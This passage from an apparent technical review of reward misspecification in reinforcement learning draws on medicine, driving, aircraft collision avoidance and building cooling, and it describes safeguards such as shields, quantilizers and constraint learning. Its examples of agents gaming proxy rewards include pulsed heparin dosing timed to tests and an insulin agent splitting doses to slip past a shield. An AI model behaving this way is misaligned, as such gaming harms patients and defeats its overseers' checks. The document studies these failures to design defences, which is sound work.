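The simulator also makes forecasting easier than it would be in daily life. Both the agent and the forecasting model receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal if it is less than three hours away. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. A surprise meal would make the glucose forecast too low, so the shield might hold back insulin that the patient needs. Skipping a scheduled meal could be more dangerous, because the shield might allow a dose based on a forecast that includes the uneaten food.

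People don't always follow recommendations, so in a further test simulated patients accepted only half of them. The shield still raised time in range by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the algorithm, although the researchers reported the best of several penalty sizes for each case.

The shield acted on 17 to 34 per cent of decisions, so these policies relied on it routinely. The shield also made the simulations more than 30 times slower. That slowdown may be acceptable for a device that acts every five minutes, but it would rule out the same approach for machines that must react in milliseconds.

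Liu and colleagues' controller has a stricter filter for unsafe doses. It uses the forecaster's past errors to estimate how far off a new forecast might be, a technique called conformal calibration. If a dose fails the check, the filter searches for the largest dose that passes, and gives none if it can't find one. Final rules cap active insulin and late-night doses.

Even with this filter, simulated patients had low glucose nearly 9 per cent of the time, possibly because the forecast covers only 30 minutes and most of a dose's effect comes later. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when a policy is likely to propose large doses.

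### Hazards that nobody has described

Like a constraint, a shield protects only against the dangers its designers have described, even if its forecasts are perfect. A shield that checked only predicted test results would not stop the heparin pump from dosing in pulses.

A shield doesn't fix omissions in the reward, so training still favours any high-reward strategy that the shield allows, even a harmful one. If a shield blocks single doses above 2 units, an insulin agent that earns more reward with 4 units can learn to give 1 unit four times. Checking the total active insulin would close that loophole, but the agent could still learn to use any that remained.

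## Using human practice to supply the missing limits

Penalties, constraints and shields all require someone to describe the danger in advance, and nobody had specified that the heparin pump shouldn't dose in pulses. Yet nurses and doctors don't dose that way. They follow many limits they have never written down, and researchers have tried to pass those limits on to agents in two ways. One is to keep the agent close to a base policy, such as clinicians' existing practice. The other is to infer from people's behaviour what they want or avoid, and train the agent on the result.

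### Distrusting rare actions

An offline agent tends to overrate actions that its records hardly contain. Pessimistic offline learning corrects for this by lowering the estimated return of poorly supported actions. In a well-known version, conservative Q-learning, the agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training minimises the usual prediction error plus an extra term:

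$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Bigl[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\right).$$

Here $D$ is the set of records and $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The first part lowers the highest estimates in each state, and the second raises the estimates for actions that clinicians took. The two roughly cancel for common actions, so the estimates for rare actions fall the most. Suppose an agent estimates a return of 90 for a dose that appears twice in the records and 85 for a dose that appears 500 times. If the first estimate is lowered by 20 points and the second by 1, the agent chooses the common dose. Perera and colleagues credit this algorithm and similar ones with making offline learning in healthcare more stable and reliable.

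Pessimism deals with missing data but does not correct a faulty reward. If the records contained many examples of pulsed dosing, a pessimistic agent rewarded for test results could still learn to dose that way.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, are meant for faulty rewards. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top share $q$, keeping the relative frequencies that those actions had under the base policy. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

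$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

Suppose ward staff give a drug in a pulse in one of every 1,000 six-hour stretches between tests. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would do so in at most one of every 100, however good the test results looked, while a maximiser would do it every time. The limit applies to every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has listed. But a tenfold increase in a common harm would be serious, and the factors multiply if the agent quantilizes each decision separately, so a harmful sequence of three decisions could become 1,000 times as likely.

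### A guarantee about the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary practice. Here $r$ is again the correlation between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ under the base policy. Let $\Delta$ be a new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation ($\sigma_R$ or $\sigma_{\tilde R}$). For any policy $\pi$ that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

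$$\Delta \ge \frac{\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The square root is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. It depends on $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

which is large when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did.

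For the heparin pump, we count each six-hour stretch between tests as one step and suppose that $r = 0.9$. Staff use a slightly higher steady rate in half of the stretches and give the dose as a pulse in one of every 1,000. Both methods always produce a good test result, compared with 80 per cent of stretches across the ward. An agent could therefore raise the proxy by half a standard deviation with either method. The table gives each quantity in standard deviations.

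| New policy | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Penalty | Lowest possible change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher steady rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | +0.07 |
| Always pulsed | 999 | 0.5 | 13.8 | −14.8 |

The theorem guarantees a small improvement from the steady rate but gives no useful guarantee about the pulses. The designers didn't need to know why pulses are dangerous.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover. With both rewards scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the leftover is the proxy minus $r$ times the true reward, and it has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$ under that policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the leftover's mean can move when the agent visits different states and actions, and this limit is the square root in the theorem. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true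 reward.

Training then maximises the proxy return minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

The algorithm can't calculate the divergence directly in a large problem, so it trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. It then penalises the agent for those that look unlike the base policy's. The algorithm therefore has to run both policies, which for most medical tasks means using a simulator.

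### Small changes in dose, large changes in glucose

Chatbot developers commonly apply a similar penalty to single actions, comparing the answers the new and old models would give to the same prompt. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, limiting actions and limiting the occupancy measure are equivalent. They are not equivalent for an insulin pump, because its errors accumulate. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step never takes a surprising action, but after some hours the patient's glucose is far above any level the base policy would have allowed.

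Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising an agent only for how its actions differ from a base policy's can't guarantee that it won't exploit a flawed proxy reward, whichever standard measure of difference the designers choose. In their counterexample, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one but can't return. With a discount factor of 0.99, suppose the base policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step and the new policy has a 2 per cent chance. That small difference raises the bad state's share of the discounted time in the two states from a half to two-thirds. If the proxy favours the bad state, the agent gains more proxy reward than it loses in penalties.

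They tested both kinds of penalty in the diabetes simulator, using a proxy reward that prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health. True reward is in thousands, and values closer to zero mean better health.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limits | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best penalty on single actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
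| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalising single actions prevented the disaster but never improved on the base policy. Penalising unfamiliar states and actions closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the traffic simulator, the two kinds of penalty did almost equally well.

These figures are for the best penalty strength found for each method, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A hospital that could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. Of the seven strengths tried for the successful method, three beat the base policy and four, including the strongest, did worse. The formula for $\lambda$ isn't enough to choose a strength, because it requires the unknown correlation $r$. At the simulator's listed $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ of 0.05, a correlation of 0.87 gives a strength of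 0.025, which worked well. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.043, close to the strength of 0.05 that scored −113.3.

The base policy in this experiment imitated a PID controller rather than human practice, and a PID controller is far more consistent than the doctors on a ward.

### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as time in range and the number of injections, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, the algorithm searches for weights $w$ under which the best policy would produce the same average features as the people did. Many weights usually fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good.

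Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the search for a reward better defined by assuming that people choose a course of action $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its reward. This means they usually choose good courses but sometimes choose worse ones. According to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, using the approach in medicine assumes that clinicians act almost optimally, that their behaviour reflects one coherent reward and that the records cover enough of their decisions. Doctors treat sepsis so differently that all three assumptions are doubtful.

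Designers also reveal something about their aims by the reward they write. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns a reward from clinical narratives, and treats stated rewards as imperfect observations of an underlying objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues had turned this idea into a method, inverse reward design, in 2017. It asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write the proxy $\tilde R$, given the environment $\tilde M$ that the designer had in mind:

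$$P(R \mid \tilde R, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde R \mid R, \tilde M)\, P(R).$$

A designer is likely to write a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they imagined. The proxy is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they considered, but weak evidence of what they want in others.

A designer who has only ever seen steady dosing might reward good heparin test results. That reward would work equally well whether the designer cared only about the tests or about clotting at all hours, so the agent can't infer from it which matters. Suppose the agent considers both equally likely. Steady dosing scores 0.8 either way. Pulsed dosing scores 1 if only the tests matter and 1/6 if every hour matters, an average of 0.58. The agent would therefore keep the dose steady unless it were more than 76 per cent sure that only the tests mattered.

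The agent can do this only if someone has included clotting between tests in its list of possible rewards, though that person doesn't have to decide how much clotting matters.

### Agents that remain unsure of their objective

Russell and Hadfield-Menell conclude more broadly that an agent should never treat its stated objective as certain. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them stop it.

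Suppose a pump is considering an unusual dose. It gives a 70 per cent chance that the dose serves the doctor's aims, with a value of 10, and a 30 per cent chance that it violates some limit the doctor cares about, with a value of −20. Giving the dose is worth 1 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the pump asks a nurse who knows which case applies, she approves only the good one, so asking is worth 7. In general, if $U$ is the uncertain value of an action,

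$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

If the nurse gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking her is worth $7 - 13e$, so it is still better than acting alone if she is wrong less than about 46 per cent of the time. But asking adds no value if the pump is programmed to treat its objective as certain.

The argument depends on the agent being uncertain about the right things. If all the rewards it considers possible leave out clotting between tests, it will grow more confident as good results come in, and stop asking. The nurse also can't veto a danger she doesn't see, and at night there may be nobody to respond to requests from a pump that makes 20 decisions an hour.

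A simpler use of the same idea is to test each policy on several plausible rewards. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) did this with ventilator policies trained on 1,118 admissions for COVID-19. The reward combined short-term measures of breathing with final outcomes such as survival. Nobody knew the right balance between the two, so the researchers scored each policy under six balances. Of 17,182 policies that had looked good under the original reward, only 56 per cent passed.

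### Inferring what people avoid

People's limits may be easier to infer than their full set of aims. Inverse constraint learning usually takes the reward as known and looks for a constraint that explains why people didn't earn more of it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint. The outer loop changes the constraint to forbid states that this policy visits and the experts don't.

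When people consistently avoid a high-reward option, that is good evidence that a rule forbids it. Suppose doctors can choose among three treatment plans, the first two with a reward of 1 each, and ten doctors in a row choose one of those two. If the third plan has a reward of 3 and no rule forbids it, the maximum-entropy model gives a probability of about one in five million that all ten would pass it over, so a ban explains their choices much better. If the third plan has a reward of −1, that probability is 52 per cent, so their choices are only weak evidence of a ban.

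By this reasoning, an algorithm could discover the rule against pulsed dosing by observing that doctors didn't give heparin just before each test, even though they could have had better test results by doing so. The algorithm would need to know the reward and the time since the last test, but nobody would have to suggest the rule.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the method to experts who share the same limits but have different aims. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

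1. Estimate which group of experts each record probably came from.
2. Adjust each group's reward weights to make its records more likely.
3. For every state that no expert visited, calculate how much more likely all the records would be if that state were forbidden.
4. Forbid the state with the largest gain, and continue until the best remaining gain falls below a threshold.

The algorithm was tested on a grid of 36 squares with 20 recorded journeys. Half of the travellers preferred grass and half preferred rocks, but none could cross water. The algorithm correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares because no traveller had entered them.

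Many such methods let the agent explore during training, which *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes as often costly or unsafe in safety-critical settings. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) instead used only sepsis records in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. They trained a model to predict doctors' decisions and patients' next states, then gave it an unrealistically high target reward to generate imaginary treatments. They treated these as violations and trained a cost function to be low for real treatments and high for imaginary ones. Finally, they trained a policy to keep that cost within a limit.

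The table compares vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality.

| Who chose the dose | Doses above 0.75 | Changes larger than 0.75 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.27% | 2.45% | Not given |
| Earlier RL agent without constraints | 7.44% | 21.00% | Not given |
| Agent with a hand-written constraint | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
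| Agent with the learned constraint | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

The hand-written constraint prevented dangerous doses by eliminating the drug altogether. The learned constraint allowed some treatment, but the agent's maximum dose was 0.11, below the typical dose of 0.15, and a patient in severe shock may need much more than the typical dose. The training method may be partly to blame, because it treats any plan that aims for unusually good results as a violation. Such a plan may be dangerous, or it may be better than what doctors did.

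### States with no way back

Another group of methods learns from deaths which treatments to avoid. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), a dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. The agent tries to identify treatments likely to lead there, and doesn't have to find the best treatment.

To do this, the agent learns a value $Q_D(s,a)$ from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The value is then minus the lowest probability of death that the best later care could achieve after treatment $a$. The policy must satisfy

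$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

If at most 30 per cent of patients could survive after a treatment, the policy can choose it at most 30 per cent of the time. If none could survive, the policy cannot choose it.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes instead of an average, which can warn clinicians earlier. The researchers intend this to give clinicians time to change the treatment, and they write that nobody should use the method on its own to exclude patients from treatment.

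Confounding makes that warning especially important. A drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients may seem to lead to a dead-end. Doctors also withdraw treatment from some patients they expect to die. If all of those patients die, no one can tell from the records whether any would have lived with more care, and an agent may classify the whole group as beyond help.

### When the records contain mistakes

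An agent that copies doctors also copies their errors. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues compares the new policy only with the base policy, here the doctors' practice, so it offers little protection if that practice is dangerous. If the base policy is close to the best possible, a corollary limits how far the new policy can fall short of the best. Otherwise, designers would need other evidence that the practice was good.

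Expert errors can also prevent an algorithm from learning a constraint. Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers only states that no expert visited as possible constraints, so if one doctor breaks a rule once, the algorithm might never learn that rule.

Written guidelines can correct this if they cover the case. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) measured how often sepsis policies broke rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines, such as giving high doses of vasopressor before enough fluid. Doctors broke them in 7.9 per cent of decisions, and two agents trained on their records in 13.1 and 18.2 per cent. Adding the rules as a constraint cut the agents' rates to 5.3 and 7.8 per cent and lowered the policies' estimated value only slightly.

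Another option is to sort good decisions from bad before learning from them. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) marked a sepsis decision as poor if the patient's organ function, lactate and blood pressure then worsened by more than the average for similar patients. They trained one policy to imitate the poor decisions, another to imitate the rest while avoiding the poor ones, and a third that mixed the two. They learned a reward that ranked the three policies from worst to best, and trained a final agent on it. Because this reward extrapolates from the difference between worse and better decisions, it can favour treatment better than any in the records.

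The final agent's estimated mortality was 11.87 per cent, compared with 14.76 for the best competing method and 21.36 for the doctors. These are off-policy estimates with an effective sample size of 860 treatment steps, out of 37,915 in the test data, so most of the data contributed little. The sorting rule is also a proxy, since it is based on only the four hours after a decision, and a decision that helps a patient in the short term can reduce their chance of long-term survival.

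### Habits that aren't safety rules

Doctors leave some treatments unused because they are dangerous, and others because the drug is expensive, the night shift is short of staff or nobody has thought of them. The records may look the same in every case, so an algorithm that learns limits from them could mistake a safe treatment for a dangerous one. Shah and colleagues' algorithm made a harmless version of this mistake when it marked ordinary squares as forbidden. In a hospital, the same mistake could lead an algorithm to permanently forbid adjusting doses at night, only because the night shift had too few nurses to do it.

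More data would help with states that people missed by chance, but not with treatments they avoid for a shared reason unrelated to safety. Inferring limits from the tempting options that people avoid makes this worse, because the algorithm cannot distinguish a promising treatment that no doctor has discovered from one that every doctor knows to avoid. The more promising the treatment looks, the more confidently the algorithm will forbid it. Clinicians could review the inferred rules and remove those that only reflect habit, if the algorithm produces rules they can read. Fang and colleagues' cost function is a neural network, which would be much harder to review.

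### How much improvement closeness allows

The more tightly designers tie an agent to existing practice, the less it can improve on that practice. Roggeveen and colleagues limited their ventilator policy to moving each of two settings by one step from its current level, because a large change could harm an unstable patient. They acknowledge that doctors can then make better decisions than the policy. If a patient suddenly needs much more oxygen and pressure, a doctor can raise both sharply, but the restricted policy can't recommend doing so.

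How much improvement an agent gives up by staying close to existing practice depends on how good that practice is. In the diabetes simulator, the best treatment was apparently not far from what the PID controller already did, and the agent achieved most of the possible improvement. In the COVID-19 simulator, where the base policy imitated a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, the true reward was −12.26 for the base policy and −2.65 for an agent trained on the true reward. The best of Laidlaw and colleagues' methods reached −10.24, closing about a fifth of the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some problems a better policy exists but their guarantee can never confirm an improvement, even when the agent would only do things the base policy sometimes does.

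Designers can loosen the limit to let the agent improve more, but they risk losing the protection. In the diabetes simulator, reducing the best penalty tenfold lowered the true reward from −47.5 to −127.0, much worse than the base policy's.

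## Driving, aircraft collision avoidance and industrial cooling

How closely an agent should follow existing practice depends on how serious its mistakes would be and how well engineers can predict them. Both vary widely outside medicine. Engineers have optimised defined objectives for cars, airliners and cooling plants, and in all three fields they struggled to specify everything people cared about.

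### Crashes in driving rewards

A reward for driving has to balance progress against collisions, traffic law, fuel use, comfort and the effects on people outside the car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail, and develops eight checks for flaws in a reward. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

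| Check | Question | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Does the reward score driving habits as well as outcomes? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 publications |
| Preference order | Does the better of two trips get the higher return? | Not in 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does the reward allow in exchange for progress? | Far too many in all 9 |
| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour that the agent has learned? | One car kept to the centre of a racetrack instead of taking the best line |
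| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore something people want? | Without a term for comfort, violent acceleration costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count one outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
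| Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out part of the problem? | 9 of the 10 studied in detail did |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Seven of the nine rewards they could calculate gave the crash a higher return, because the points for covering half the route outweighed the penalty for crashing. This fault is the opposite of the one that let the simulated car gain reward by waiting on its on-ramp instead of driving.

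The third check asks how often a car could crash before it would be better to leave it parked. If a share $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the two choices are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 100 for a crash. A successful 10-kilometre trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores −95, and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked score the same on average at 9.5 successful trips per crash, which is one crash every 100 kilometres. For a reward this simple, the break-even distance per crash always equals the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so a designer who would tolerate only one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

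Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still score higher by driving than by parking. One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world standards.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for a crash low. If the penalty is large, an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn not to drive at all, and may never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or start with a low penalty and gradually raise it to its proper value.

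Reward shaping is harder to spot because the behaviour it encourages usually accompanies good driving. The reward functions in the publications favoured keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail came with an explanation of which terms measured the goal and which were only hints.

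The review found no spectacular loopholes, probably because designers set rewards by trial and error and would have changed any reward in which they saw one. But a reward adjusted this way suits the algorithm and the length of training used to test it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer, and longer training on a flawed reward can make behaviour worse.

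Official measures of driving can mislead too. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over early may prevent a collision, so the car's distance per disengagement falls while its distance per collision rises.

The study covers published research, not the software in commercial robotaxis. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same concerns and finds that researchers still give reward design too little attention. Good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, so one fixed set of reward weights may not suit every journey. The review adds that the same limitations apply to non-RL driving systems that optimise an objective.

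### Aircraft advice computed in advance

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows a large set of if-then rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led development of a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a table of numbers.

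ACAS X doesn't learn by trial and error. Engineers specify an MDP, and a computer calculates the best advice for every state before the system ever flies. ACAS X is therefore an optimised model rather than a trained agent, but it depends on a well-chosen objective just as an RL agent does. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the calculation for vertical advice:

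1. Describe each encounter by the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until they are too close horizontally.
2. Assign probabilities to what happens next, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response.
3. Assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision, and smaller costs to giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it.
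4. Start at the moment of possible collision and work backwards, one time step at a time.

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The backward calculation gives each piece of advice $a$ in each state $s$ an expected total cost:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ is the next state. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, for a model that might need as many as 10 million states. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second. It averages the cost of each possible action over the states the aircraft might be in, and advises the action with the lowest average.

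An example with invented penalties shows how the system can end up delaying its advice. Suppose giving advice carries a penalty of 1 and a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000. Two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, and advice now would leave a 0.005 per cent chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 1.5. If the system waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that the aircraft will drift apart without advice. Otherwise it gives advice later, which leaves a 0.02 per cent chance of a near collision and an expected penalty of 3. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 1.2, so the system waits, although this raises the chance of a near collision from 0.005 to 0.008 per cent. If the penalty for a near collision were 100,000, the system would give the advice immediately.

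The real table also delays advice in some encounters of this kind, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting can avoid an unnecessary alert or advice in the wrong direction that the system would later have to reverse.

Some requirements did not fit in the MDP. For example, an aircraft near the ground should not receive advice to descend, but its height above the ground is not part of the state. ACAS X handles this by adding further penalties during flight. It uses the same method to stop two equipped aircraft from both climbing or both descending.

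### Fifteen months of tuning

The first set of penalties produced a system that avoided collisions well but gave pilots poor advice. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of changes over 15 months. The team simulated millions of encounters using a statistical model of US air traffic, which they had built from nine months of radar recordings. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an alert.

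All nine versions had a much lower overall collision risk than TCAS, but the first reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter, its advice changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. This version also issued advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 per cent more often than TCAS did. Pilots are reluctant to make such crossings even when they are the safest choice.

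The team found faults like these by measuring far more than collisions and alerts, and by examining hundreds of encounters individually. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. Their changes included:

- **Reversals:** a higher cost for the first reversal and an infinite cost for any further one.
- **Disruptive advice:** a cost that grows with the difference between the aircraft's present vertical speed and the advised one.
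- **Long alerts:** a small reward for ending an alert.

An infinite penalty would have banned every reversal, which would have been dangerous. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the TCAS advice would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

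By its ninth version, ACAS X had cut reversals by about two-thirds and altitude crossings by about half compared with TCAS. In simulation, TCAS reduced the probability of a near collision to 3.60 per cent of its level with no system, and ACAS X reduced it to 1.48 per cent. However, ACAS X strengthened its advice 6 per cent more often than TCAS, because it starts with the least disruptive advice that should work.

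The tuning could not correct for a situation that the model left out, in which aircraft deliberately fly close together to land on closely spaced parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an early version gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS during these approaches. The developers then built a separate table for these operations, to be used for an aircraft that the crew selects.

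Katz and colleagues report that two later series of flight tests, with 279 scripted encounters, exposed performance problems, and that nine months of operational flying led to further changes in the alerts and tracking software. Even a system that works as designed protects only the aircraft it covers. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington even though TCAS performed as intended. A helicopter version of ACAS X is meant to extend the protection.

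### What the proofs cover

Simulation can miss a rare failure, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) also examined the table mathematically in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. For each piece of advice, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. They proved the regions correct with theorem-proving software, then compared them with the table's advice.

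Assumptions about how the pilot responds make it possible to calculate when advice from the collision avoidance system ACAS X is safe. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and ACAS X advises one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft reaches the advised speed after another 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet, and needs 2.4 seconds more to be 100 feet above the other aircraft. The advice is safe only if the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for at least 10.6 seconds. The published model is stricter because it allows for a pilot who moves the wrong way before reacting.

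Jeannin and colleagues showed that parts of the table were safe under these assumptions. They also found counterexamples, states in which following the table could lead to a near collision, and passed them to the developers. A counterexample warrants investigation but doesn't prove a fault, because the method rejects any advice that isn't safe indefinitely, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time.

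As restated in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the proof shows that the aircraft never collide if the encounter starts safely and the system gives only advice that meets the safety condition. The original work assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and it leaves out the extra penalties the system adds in flight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach to intruders that change their motion.

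The verifiers could do this because "no near collision" is a short, exact requirement that doesn't depend on how the table was made. Meeting that requirement isn't enough, because the proof applies only to pilots who follow the advice, and a pilot confused by the ten reversals in 21 seconds might not.

### Cooling buildings with 83 constraints

Large buildings use chillers, pumps and cooling towers to produce cold water for air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane let an RL agent run this equipment at two sites. The reward was the negative of the equipment's energy use, so on its own it would favour switching everything off and letting the building get hot.

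The team therefore put every other requirement into 83 constraints. Of these, 59 limited the agent's actions, such as the temperature setting of a chiller, and 24 limited sensor readings that the actions would affect. Every five minutes, the agent followed these steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on actions.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the constrained sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
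3. Discard every combination that might break a limit on a reading.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the best energy prediction, adjusted for uncertainty, or 5 per cent of the time try a promising one whose effect is less certain.

For an upper limit $u$, a combination passes the third step only if $\mu + \sigma \le u$, where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the limit is 45°F, the agent would discard a combination with an average prediction of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.7°F, because their sum is 45.2°F. Like a shield, this filter is reliable only if its predictions are accurate.

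The old rule-based controller remained as a backup. It took over if the agent found no permitted action or broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. Either company could also switch the agent off at any time, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. The building's own software also checked each action and could change it.

Over three months at each site, the agent and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, the team found that the agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept readings within their limits about as well as the old controller, which Trane had tuned before the test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad or lasting rollout. The trials also took place between the hot and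 cold seasons, and the agent saved less energy when the weather was warm and demand was high.

### Limits that operators knew but could not list

Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every limit in advance because nobody had asked them to before. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get managers to set a penalty for each violation, which would have required a numerical value for every kind of discomfort or wear.

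Some of the first constraints were too strict. They sometimes conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action, and sometimes ruled out settings that the old controller used routinely. The engineers found these mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the constraints. Such a comparison can reveal a limit that is too tight, but it may not reveal a missing limit until the agent does something the old controller never did.

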